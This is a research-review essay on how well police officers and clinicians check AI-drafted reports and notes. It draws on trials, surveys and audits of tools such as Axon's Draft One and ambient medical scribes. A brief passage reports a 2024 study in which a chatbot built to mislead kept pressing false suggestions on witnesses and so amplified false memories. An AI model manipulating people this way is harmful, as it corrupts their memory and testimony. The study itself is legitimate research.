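This is a new version of an old finding. In 1978, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a similar accident and found that misleading information about a road sign made their later memory less accurate. The effect was larger when people received the information just before the memory test than straight after the event. This is a concern for officers who reread their reports shortly before testifying.

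In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details impaired people's memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

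The researchers also tested two safeguards, actively looking for errors in the report and watching body-camera footage. Both largely reduced the harm. The same team more cautiously called the protection "partial" in a conference poster abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026).

Footage is only a partial remedy, because a report can affect how people remember it. In *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017), participants watched body-camera video, read an officer's misleading report, or did both. According to Discover's summary, a false report could lead people to remember things that weren't in the footage. AI didn't write these reports, but the effect doesn't seem to depend on who wrote the text. An officer checking a draft should probably replay the relevant passage while reading the sentence, rather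 than rely on having watched the video earlier.

Some police tools interview the officer instead of working from a recording, and their questions could introduce errors. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) compared ways of putting misleading questions to witnesses. A chatbot based on a language model misled people on 36.4% of responses, compared with 21.6% for a written survey. The researchers designed the chatbot to mislead, and it kept pressing its false suggestion when people were unsure. A police product shouldn't do that, but it could still ask a leading question if it misunderstood an earlier answer.

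Memory change is the mechanism here with the strongest direct evidence for AI-written text. The main gap is that none of these experiments tested officers recalling an incident they had attended. Having sights, sounds and decisions from a real scene to remember might make an officer's memory harder to change, while stress and a run of similar calls might make it easier.

The ACLU argues that the contamination of officers' memories can't be solved even in theory. The results on safeguards count against this if the goal is fewer false memories. But they don't help much when a court needs to know whether a particular officer remembers an event or only remembers reading about it, because a safeguard that works for most people may not have worked for that officer.

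### When drafts help, and when people distrust them

The errors people miss in a draft have to be compared with the errors they make when they write alone. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which raters accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. If unaided reports fall short that often, a draft could improve the final text even when the signer misses some of its mistakes.

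Whether an AI draft makes people more accurate depends on how often the draft is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without help. If, for example, a correct draft raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 40, the tool would help on average as long as fewer than one draft in five was wrong. But that average wouldn't help a defendant whose report was wrong, particularly if the prosecutor couldn't tell which reports were wrong.

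In the Yale study, nine of the 12 students with the lowest-scoring notes improved after seeing the AI version, while eight of the top 12 got worse. This may not mean that drafts help weaker writers, because chance would produce the same pattern. Students who score unusually low or high on one note tend to score closer to the average on the next, whether or not they see an AI draft in between.

Not everyone trusts these tools. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. These clinicians seem to have behaved quite differently from the 20 doctors in the message experiment, although an edit for tone or length doesn't show that a doctor checked the medical facts.

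Distrust may not protect people much. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants said they valued AI summaries less than user reviews and would side with the reviews if the two disagreed. In practice, the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way. The study didn't involve official records, but a sceptical officer or doctor could also underestimate how much a draft influences them, and may treat being wary of it as a substitute for checking it.

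### Training, experience and warnings

A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

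Both scores cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors, so the drop on those three was probably larger. The trial shows that such errors can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

Experience in the subject seems to help more. In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, more advanced trainees were also much less prone to automation bias, though only 20 trainees took part.

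This finding may not carry over well to police reports. An experienced radiologist can look at a scan and see that the draft is wrong. An experienced officer may recognise an implausible account of a traffic stop, but is no better placed than a recruit who was also there to know whether a neighbour said ten o'clock or eleven.

The effect of a warning probably depends on what it asks people to do. A general notice that AI makes mistakes mainly encourages scepticism, and the participants in *First Impressions* were already sceptical. Spearing and colleagues instead had people look for errors, which did reduce the damage. A department could therefore ask officers to check every name, time and quotation against the recording, rather than remind them to be careful.

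Showing people the AI's reasoning is less promising. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors answered a case, saw the AI's answer, and then saw its reasoning, and they could revise their answer at each step. When the AI's answer was biased, the doctors' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't help. The doctors tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor, so at least some seem to have sensed a problem they couldn't correct. However, the estimates were very imprecise, and an unchanged answer isn't a failure if it was already right.

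A recording or scan lets the reader check a draft against an independent source, whereas an explanation is more text from the same system. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A button that plays the ten seconds of audio a sentence is based on might therefore help more than another training course, but none of these experiments compared the two.

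## Do police officers and their supervisors check AI-drafted reports?

No field study has timed how long police officers spend reading an AI draft or counted the errors they remove from it. Researchers have instead measured how long whole reports take, how experienced supervisors rate the finished text, and whether those supervisors would approve it. Departments' own accounts and a few well-publicised mistakes add some detail. All of this is only indirect evidence of checking, and the most rigorous study is about speed.

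### The Manchester trial

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of Draft One, run with patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. The researchers assigned 42 officers to use the tool and 43 to write reports as usual, and registered their analysis plan before collecting data. The Draft One group watched a 17-minute training video, and the training repeatedly stressed that officers had to verify what the AI wrote.

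A study of 755 reports in Manchester measured only the minutes between an officer opening a report in the records system and submitting it for approval. Officers with Axon's Draft One weren't significantly faster than those without it. Axon's marketing had quoted an officer whose agency spent 82% less time on reports.

| Reports analysed | Average without AI | Difference with AI | 95% range for the difference |
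|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 min | 30 min less | 107 less to 48 more |
| Without the longest 5% | 47 min | 3 min more | 4 less to 10 more |
| Under four hours | 51 min | 2 min more | 6 less to 10 more |
| Under one hour | 30 min | under 1 min more | 3 less to 4 more |

The ranges come from the standard errors that Adams and colleagues published. The main planned analysis, in the first row, is too imprecise to settle much. Its average is twice the department's historical figure of 55 minutes because a few reports stayed open for a very long time, presumably while officers answered other calls or went home. The other rows are more precise, but dropping long reports could hide a time saving if the tool mainly shortened those reports.

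The most useful analysis kept every report and used the logarithm of the time to reduce the influence of extreme values. It estimated a time saving of about 2%, with a range from 20% faster to 20% slower. The trial's results are therefore consistent with a modest saving, but not with one near 82%. A wider comparison of 6,084 reports over a year also found no significant change.

Draft One writes a narrative in seconds, but the study found that it didn't save officers time. Matthew Barter, the Manchester lieutenant who co-wrote the study, offered an explanation in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. He thinks officers spent the time verifying and correcting the drafts, and still had to do data entry that the AI couldn't handle. If he is right about the checking, the lack of a time saving is good news for anyone who relies on the reports.

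But the data would look much the same if officers had checked very little. Many officers already use templates for common calls, so writing the narrative may not have taken long even without AI. Much of the work is filling in separate entries for each witness, suspect and piece of property. An officer who barely read the draft and spent 45 minutes on forms could take as long as one who filled in the forms quickly and replayed the footage.

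The study covered one department and tested the version of Draft One available in spring 2024, which ran on GPT-4. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and a better model should leave officers fewer errors to fix. That could save them time, although the model would still not fill in the property forms.

### What the officers and supervisors thought

After the trial, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (*Writing at the speed of hype*, 2025) surveyed the department's patrol officers and supervisors. Of the officers who had used Draft One, 48% said it saved them time.

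Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and former police officer, said on RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* that the officers were wrong, because the timestamps showed no time saved. That goes slightly too far, since an average near zero could include some officers who got faster and others who got slower. However, officers in the control group held similar views of the tool's speed and usefulness even though the trial hadn't given it to them, so the enthusiasm doesn't seem to depend on experience with the tool.

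Barter's simpler explanation is that using the tool takes less thought, which feels like saving time. He may well be right. If so, that is a problem for review, because checking a draft against a recording takes concentration, and an officer who feels relieved of mental work may not be concentrating much.

Supervisors told Boehme and colleagues that the quality and completeness of reports had noticeably improved. But the supervisors had a roster of the officers who received the training, so they could have expected better reports from those officers. To find out whether the reports were better, someone had to judge them without knowing which officers had been trained.

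### Ninety-two supervisors who didn't know which reports used AI

In a 2026 study, Adams and other researchers asked 92 officers of sergeant rank or above to rate police reports without knowing which ones used AI. These reviewers had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. They gave 354 ratings of 80 reports from a randomised trial, covering clarity, completeness, grammar, accuracy and usefulness, among other things. According to the ACLU, officers had written 20 of the 80 reports with Draft One.

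Overall quality didn't differ reliably between the two groups, but reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). In a summary quoted by the ACLU, Adams describes this as a drop from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Reviewers did no better than chance when asked to pick out the AI-assisted reports, and they approved about 22% of reports in each group.

The accuracy result (p = 0.038) is easy to overstate because the study compared six ratings. If AI had no effect on any of the six ratings, a difference in accuracy at least this large would appear about 4% of the time. But at least one of the six would produce a p-value that low about a fifth of the time if the ratings were independent. They are related, so the true figure is somewhat lower, but still well above 4%.

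Adams also reports that the AI-assisted reports scored worse on all six ratings. If the ratings were independent and each was equally likely to favor either kind of report, all six would favor the same kind only about 3% of the time. But they aren't independent, because a reviewer who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on everything. And with only 20 AI-assisted reports, a few bad ones could account for much of the gap. The finding should be replicated with more reports from several departments before anyone treats it as settled.

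A supervisor who wasn't at the scene can notice a contradiction, a vague passage or an unlikely sequence of events. The false sentence in the Australian test, about earlier threats to a woman's life, has none of those faults. The accuracy ratings are therefore evidence of how accurate the reports seemed, which may differ from how many errors they contained.

### What equal approval means for supervision

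Supervisors would have approved only 22% of the reports, which doesn't suggest that they approve reports automatically. Adams says this rate matches earlier estimates of how often real reports pass on the first attempt. But the supervisors were no stricter with the reports they considered less accurate.

Experienced police managers rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, but they couldn't tell which reports were AI-assisted and approved them as often as the others. The ACLU concludes from the ratings that polished AI prose doesn't fool these managers, but this is only half right. If a department counts on sergeants to stop bad drafts, the approvals matter more than the accuracy ratings.

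Suppose 10% of conventional reports and 15% of AI-drafted ones reached supervisors with a serious factual error, and supervisors approved reports for reasons unrelated to those errors. The approved reports would contain serious errors at the same 10% and 15% rates. Supervision would improve the reports in other ways, but it wouldn't reduce the share with serious errors that the officer had missed.

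Returning a report may not help much either. If a sergeant sends one back because it lacks a witness's phone number, the officer has no particular reason to recheck a quotation while adding the number. To provide a second check on the facts, the supervisor would have to compare at least some passages with the recording.

One weakness of this argument is that the approval rates may not really be equal. If reviewers spread their ratings evenly, about 88 of the 354 concerned AI-assisted reports. With so few ratings, the true rates could differ by roughly ten percentage points in either direction, and by more after accounting for several people having rated the same report. A modest drop in perceived accuracy may also be too small to change a decision that depends on many things.

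In the computer analysis of the text, the AI-assisted reports were more complex and harder to read, but supervisors' ratings didn't track either measure of complexity. Supervisors rated these reports as less complete, as expected from a tool that only has a transcript, but still approved them at the usual rate. Adams argues that departments should retrain supervisors on what makes a good report for readers outside the police. Supervisors' inability to recognise AI text seems less important, since nobody asks them to identify it and a label on the report would solve the problem.

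### Axon's own study

Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* reported a more favourable result. The company gave narratives to 24 outside experts in law enforcement, criminal law, and equity and inclusion, who didn't know which ones began as AI drafts. Each expert rated ten narratives from 1 to 5, with two experts rating each narrative. Axon originally reported 120 narratives but later corrected this to 118, after excluding one that reviewers had seen only in part and one that named Draft One.

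The Draft One narratives scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75). They scored about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

| | Blinded study by Adams | Axon's study |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 80, including 20 with AI | 118, including 59 with AI |
| Where they came from | A randomised trial | Customers who share data with Axon |
| Reviewers | 92 police supervisors | 24 experts from several fields |
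| Ratings of reports | 354 | 236 |
| Rated accuracy? | Yes | No |
| Asked about approval? | Yes | No |

The biggest difference in design is that a randomised trial assigns officers to use the tool by chance. Axon instead compared reports from officers who happened to use Draft One with reports from officers who didn't, after filtering both sets by length and type of incident. Departments that try a new product early may also have better writers or stricter supervisors, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the software.

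Axon also sells the product, chose the narratives and decided what the experts would rate. The five qualities it chose left out accuracy, the one on which Adams found a significant difference. The Manchester trial had no declared funding or conflicts of interest, although one of its researchers worked for the department being studied. Sponsorship doesn't make Axon's numbers wrong, and its experts were also blinded. The p-values for terminology and coherence are 0.033 and 0.019 across five comparisons, so these results need the same caution as the accuracy result.

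Reviewers in both studies saw little or no difference between AI-assisted and other reports in most respects, and Axon's finding that the AI writes smoother prose is believable. The studies conflict on readability. Axon suggests that Draft One's language is more accessible to all audiences, but the computer analysis in the blinded study found AI-assisted reports harder to read. That study also found that human ratings didn't follow complexity, so Axon's experts could have missed the problem.

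Leaving out accuracy makes another of Axon's measures hard to interpret. The company found that Draft One narratives used fewer strongly active words to describe suspects, such as "run" rather than "walk", and says this may better support the presumption of innocence. It does if the calmer word is accurate, but writing "walk" when the suspect ran is an error, and only the footage can show which happened.

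### Departments that found errors or gave up the tool

Police in Lafayette, Indiana, tested another Axon product, Form One, which fills in names, addresses and similar details on report forms. Forbes obtained officers' emails about it through a public records request, and Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes the July 2026 Forbes article. After seven months, many officers thought the tool wasted time. It got names and number plates wrong even when someone had said them clearly on the footage. One officer said a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to the product, implying that the finished version would work better.

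These emails are some of the only direct evidence of officers correcting AI errors during ordinary work. "I know it has inaccuracies that I will have to edit," one officer wrote. But an officer who missed a wrong number plate wouldn't have complained about it, so the emails can't show how many errors went uncorrected. Form One's mistakes are also unusually easy to check, because the correct plate is generally in the officer's notes or on the video. Many claims in a narrative are harder to check.

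The Anchorage Police Department in Alaska tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). Proof News reports that the department's analysis reached a similar conclusion to the Manchester trial. Manchester also chose not to deploy the tool. Adams told RTI International that Draft One alone would have cost about 11% of what the department had left after payroll. Both decisions were based at least partly on time and money, and neither shows whether officers read the drafts properly.

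Sergeant Keel told FOX 13 News of the frog report from Heber City, Utah, as quoted by Techdirt: "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports." This suggests that the department learned this from an accident rather than from its preparations.

Fradella and White's 10% figure for the pilot in Warren, Michigan, measures only how much officers wrote, which is about 50 words in a 500-word report. The figure would be the same whether an officer added details a microphone misses, such as injuries and gestures, and then checked the other 450 words against the footage, or only filled in the bracketed gaps.

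### Officers who report real savings

Many officers say the tools help. Keel estimates that they save six to eight hours a week. Colorado departments told Westword that the technology frees 30% to 40% of an officer's time. Some of those departments have switched off an optional check on whether officers read the draft. Jason Lucas, an Oklahoma City detective, told the COPS Office that the technology can save time and make officers more accountable, and that it has improved Lucas's own writing.

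Fresno's police chief estimates a 20% time saving but acknowledges having no scientific way to calculate it, according to Gov1's *Can AI help police do their jobs?*. In the same article, Axon says officers save an average of about 23 minutes per report. The company told Proof News that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes each. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a paper by the developers of a different system, reports that officers who tried that system said they saved 22 minutes, or 42% of their usual writing time.

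The agreement between these figures is limited evidence that they are accurate, because the developers' figure comes from officers' own estimates, as did the 82% that Axon advertised. The Manchester survey shows how far such estimates can differ from measured times. In the summary quoted by the ACLU, Adams cites a 2025 study by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird in which a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

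Still, some of the savings are probably real. Manchester's result is an average for one patrol division using an early version, and an officer who types slowly or handles long interviews might save much more time than a typical colleague. How the officer saved the time is what matters to the reader of the police report.

Fortune reports that Sergeant Matt Gilmore of Oklahoma City and a police dog searched for suspects for nearly an hour. Gilmore would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing the report, but the AI produced one in eight seconds. Replaying the whole recording would have taken longer than writing the report by hand. An officer in his position can save time only by relying on memory, reading the transcript or checking selected passages.

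Gilmore called the report "100% accurate" but didn't remember hearing one remark in it, another officer's mention of a car's colour. The claim was justified only if Gilmore had checked that detail against the recording or another source.

Anthony Berghammer, a data scientist on the RTI International podcast, worries that officers will skim a draft once because it reads better than anything they could write. Adams expects them to remember less when they review text instead of writing it. He recommends that officers begin with their own outline, notes or spoken account, let the AI turn it into prose, and then read and edit every sentence. This method sounds sensible, but nobody has tested it with police officers, and it would use up some of the time departments are paying to save.

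### How to measure the checking

A department could directly measure how well officers review AI drafts by taking a random sample of reports. Someone who hadn't written them would compare the AI's first draft and the filed version with the footage, then count the errors the officer removed, missed or added. A matching sample of reports written without AI would show how many mistakes officers make on their own. The software could also measure effort by recording how long the draft was open and which parts of the footage the officer played.

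Missing drafts have been the main obstacle to this comparison. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One's text disappeared when the officer closed the window. California agencies have had to keep first drafts since January 2026, so researchers could make the comparison there if an agency also kept the footage and agreed to share it.

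## Do clinicians check AI-drafted notes before signing?

Hospitals often have both the AI's draft and the signed note, while many police departments don't have both versions of their reports. Researchers have compared the two versions of medical notes across tens of thousands of visits. They know much less about how clinicians check the drafts, because nobody seems to have published logs of how long clinicians spend reading them. According to *From authoring to editing*, a framework for training junior doctors, relying on a human reviewer works only if the review happens and the reviewer is competent, and published evidence doesn't establish either condition.

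Fox and colleagues explain that in Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarises a visit doesn't count as a medical device, because a clinician reviews the summary.

### The UC Davis pilot

The University of California, Davis, tested an ambient scribe in July and August 2024. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports that 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes with it. Researchers checked 356 of the notes for errors and measured edits in 960.

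The physicians rated drafts from their own visits, usually on the same day. They scored each error they found by how much harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Omissions affected 18% of drafts, and invented content affected 11.5%. In 9.3%, the software misattributed real remarks or wrongly included them. In 19 drafts (5.3%), at least one error scored 4 or 5 out of 5, meaning a serious or imminent risk. In one draft, the software wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes. In another, it added an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the doctor hadn't proposed.

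The 5.3% therefore measures errors in the drafts that reached doctors, who may have corrected all of them before signing. It probably underestimates the errors in those drafts, because only the doctor who would sign each draft checked it. If a doctor forgot that a patient had mentioned weight loss, its omission from the draft wouldn't be counted. Fox and colleagues describe a preprint by a scribe vendor in which an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. That gap is large, though some of the automated flags may have been false alarms.

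The vendor supplied the edit figures. Physicians changed 9.0% of the words in the median note and left 14.9% of notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

### How many serious errors do doctors sign?

At those rates, about 53 of every 1,000 drafts would contain a serious error, and doctors would sign about 149 without changing a word. If unedited drafts were as likely as the others to contain a serious error, doctors would sign about 8 drafts per 1,000 with a serious error and no edits (1,000 × 0.053 × 0.149), or about 60 over the two-month pilot. The 5.3% is based on only 19 drafts with serious errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4% to 8.2%, which would mean 5 to 12 such notes per 1,000.

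This estimate is based on the assumption that unedited drafts are as error-prone as the rest, which in effect means that nobody checked them. A doctor who reads a draft and spots a false diagnosis will correct it, and the note then no longer counts as unedited. If doctors had properly checked half of the unedited notes, the figure would fall to about 4, and if they had checked all of them, it would be close to zero. It could exceed 8 if doctors tend to skip the check after long, complicated visits and the software makes more mistakes on those. On balance, 8 looks too high for the unedited notes.

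Taylor's paper doesn't link the error ratings to the edit data, and linking them wouldn't have helped much. If the overlap were random, the 960 of 7,545 notes with edit data would include about 45 of the rated drafts, and about seven of those would be unedited. At a serious-error rate of 5.3%, we would expect less than one serious error in seven drafts. A proper test would compare several hundred unedited drafts with recordings of the visits, but some AI scribes never store the recordings.

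The other 45 serious errors would be in drafts that doctors did edit. If doctors missed more than about 18% of those, edited notes would contain more signed errors than unedited ones. In the experiment with patient messages, doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts. At that rate, 30 of the 45 errors would remain, bringing the total to 38 per 1,000 notes when those in unedited notes are included. That estimate is probably too high, because the UC Davis physicians noticed all of these errors when they were asked to look for them in a survey. However, doctors don't get that prompt on an ordinary clinic day. A hospital that investigated only its unedited notes could easily miss most of the serious errors its doctors sign.

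### Why edit rates are a poor measure of checking

Doctors, like police officers, can review a draft without editing it, and correcting even a dangerous error can mean changing only a few words. Deleting "has diabetes" from a 400-word note removes 0.5% of the text, so a doctor who caught the worst error in the pilot could still be among those who edited least.

A high edit rate can be just as misleading, because clinicians may edit drafts they consider good. The UC Davis physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated but left only 14.9% of notes unedited. If both samples are representative, they edited at least half of all notes despite having no concerns about the draft. The clearest case is the ear, nose and throat specialists, who gave all 26 drafts they rated a perfect score yet changed a median of 34.4% of the words, about four times as much as family doctors did. There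 were only three of these specialists, and the ratings and edits may come from different notes, but they seem to have been rewriting good drafts in their own style.

The vendor's formula also distorts the result because it divides the number of words added, replaced or deleted by the length of the final note. A doctor who cuts a 600-word draft to 300 words and makes no other edits is counted as having changed 100% of the note, even if one of the remaining sentences is false.

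*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who used ambient AI. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. When asked how much of the documentation they corrected, 41% said nearly all of it and 16% said a tenth or less. Some of the doctors who corrected nearly all of it were probably fixing more than errors.

Taylor recommends monitoring the share of notes that doctors leave unedited, to detect changes in how carefully they review them. But this share would rise if doctors stopped reading the notes and also if the software improved. To tell these causes apart, a hospital would have to check a sample of signed notes against what happened.

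### What clinicians change, and why

Most of the detailed evidence on edits comes from another campus, the University of California, Irvine. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares 71,173 sections of notes before and after editing, from visits between December 2023 and April 2025. Clinicians mostly shortened the notes. The number of everyday medical terms, such as "high blood pressure", fell by 28%, and the number of professional terms, such as "hypertension", fell by 29%. Clinicians directly swapped only about 1% of the everyday terms they deleted for professional equivalents.

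Of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to classify, four changed no terms in any section. Another 28 edited about eight times as heavily as the typical clinician. The typical clinician left the terms unchanged in 5.5% of sections, so unchanged text doesn't come only from a few people who never edit. However, the count would miss a dose changed from 50 to 500 milligrams, because no term changes.

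Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) read 713 edits from 200 notes for *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*. The edits mostly concerned clinical facts. Tests, procedures or orders were involved in 40%, symptoms in 30%, medicines in 27% and diagnoses in 26%, with some edits counted more than once. Only 7% concerned tone or degree of certainty. In one example, the draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg, which required reading the line.

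These results are good evidence that many clinicians read for content. But the sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, and the researchers didn't check whether the draft or the final version was correct. A clinician who adds a detail may be fixing an omission or adding something nobody said during the visit.

The same group then asked clinicians for their reasons. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 regular users in early 2026. The numbers who mentioned each reason were:

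- 26 for a more professional or concise note
- 25 for detail that their specialty expects
- 25 for billing, legal or evidentiary requirements
- 17 for correcting inaccuracies

Accuracy came last, although the errors they described were serious. One draft recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's. Another included a chemotherapy order for a different patient after a nurse came into the room to discuss it.

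The billing edits deserve some suspicion. An oncology clinician said the consent discussion had to "list everything, just to be able to bill", in more detail than clinicians naturally use with patients. A neurosurgeon described making sure the note showed enough weeks of physical therapy for an insurer to approve an operation. Such additions may well be true, but clinicians have a financial reason to make them. They would also raise the edit rate of a clinician who never checked the draft's facts.

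Legal caution also affects how clinicians word their notes. One specialist writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", in case lupus is diagnosed later. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced wording, they added hedges more often than they removed them. Some of these hedges protect the clinician, but others correct the draft, since clinicians also complained that the software could turn a spoken "possibly" into a definite diagnosis.

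Clinicians rarely report errors in AI-drafted notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined feedback on 50,123 visits at the University of California, San Francisco, between June 2024 and October 2025. Clinicians left written comments on 467 of the visits, under 1%. Medication errors were the largest group of safety-related comments, at 18.5%. One clinician wrote 151 of the comments, and 415 of the 470 physicians never commented. They may have been correcting errors without reporting them or missing them, and a hospital that relies on complaints can't tell which.

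### How good are the drafts?

The three products that Fox and colleagues tested between June and August 2026 are the newest systems with a published audit. Most studies comparing AI-drafted notes with clinicians' own notes instead score overall quality on a standard scale. The largest was a Veterans Health Administration study, summarised in UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* includes a small comparison from an outpatient clinic, and the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* covers two studies from emergency departments.

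| Source | Systems | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Three products, mid-2026 | 565 notes from 142 recorded or scripted consultations | 31.3% of notes had a verified failure |
| UW Medicine | 11 unnamed tools | Five simulated visits, 18 clinicians, 30 blinded raters | Clinicians' notes scored higher in all five |
| *Performance, acceptability, and impact* | One scribe | 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments | AI 37.06 out of 40, clinicians 34.6 |
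| *Ambient Documentation Systems* | Abridge and human scribes | 710 emergency visits | Similar for adults, AI worse for children |
| *Ambient Documentation Systems* | DAX and Abridge | Crossover trial with 18 emergency physicians | DAX 39, Abridge 36.5 |

The human notes in the veterans' study and the outpatient comparison were written under different conditions, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Clinicians in the veterans' study wrote notes from recordings, away from a real clinic, while the outpatient clinicians wrote theirs during normal practice, presumably with other patients waiting. The outpatient clinicians' notes lost points mainly for thoroughness and organisation and were slightly more accurate than the AI's (4.83 against 4.67 out of 5). A high overall score can therefore hide inaccuracies, which are what a signer most needs to check for.

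The veterans' study also included difficult audio, such as a speaker wearing a mask. The AI notes scored worst for a patient with back pain, averaging 20.3 out of 50, compared with 43.8 for the clinicians' notes, according to Federal Practitioner. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told the magazine that no research examines the note after a clinician has edited it. The Irvine studies do compare drafts with edited notes, but they don't measure the accuracy of the signed version.

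It is hard to say how much the drafts have improved since the UC Davis pilot. Language models have become far more capable, but the UC Davis physicians and Fox and colleagues used very different methods to find errors. Both reported the share of notes with omissions, which was 18% for the UC Davis drafts in 2024 and 15.4% in Fox and colleagues' 2026 audit. The visits were different, and the tools in the audit had no access to patient records, which might have helped them avoid some errors. Still, the figures give little reason to think omissions have become rare.

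### Copied and templated notes before AI

Doctors signed text they hadn't written for that visit long before ambient scribes existed. Electronic records let them copy yesterday's note into today's, or insert a template describing a normal examination. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Wrenn and colleagues in which 54–78% of the text in hospital notes duplicated earlier notes. A fair comparison for an AI draft is therefore often a mostly copied note that the doctor may not have reread either.

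Text copied from an earlier note was usually true once, so when it is wrong, it is typically out of date, such as a medicine that the patient stopped taking last month. A template can record an examination that never took place. An AI scribe drafts each note from the conversation at that visit, which should reduce outdated text but can introduce new errors every time. Two of the three products that Fox and colleagues audited recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. Once a doctor signs such a note, the next doctor can copy the error into later notes.

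Notes that doctors write themselves also contain unsupported statements, so they aren't an error-free baseline for judging AI drafts. In a vendor's study that Fox and colleagues describe, reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Vendors have an interest in favorable comparisons, and a doctor might correctly record something that isn't in the audio.

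Human review can greatly reduce errors. The review *For the record* reports that human checking cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces obvious nonsense, though. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic whose scribe turned the blood-pressure drug nebivolol into a Dutch phrase meaning that the patient reported no fun. Any reader would notice that error, but might miss a wrong dose that looked plausible.

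### Do the benefits leave time for checking?

The best-documented benefit of AI scribes is improved clinician well-being, while the time savings are modest. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual methods. According to HealthDay's *AI-based ambient scribes may reduce physician documentation time, burnout* (2025), the findings suggest less documentation time and better well-being. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* cites a multicentre US evaluation in which self-reported burnout fell within 30 days, too short a period to show whether the effect lasts.

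Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* compared more than 1,800 AI scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. Users spent somewhat less time on records, but after-hours work didn't differ significantly between the groups. *Beyond Time Saved* describes a meta-analysis that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload, based mostly on weak studies.

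Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) had observers sit in on 169 consultations at a Singapore hospital for *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. The scribe, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, cut documentation time from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per visit. The 4.5 minutes included waiting for the draft, reviewing it, editing it and copying it into the record, which the observers didn't time separately.

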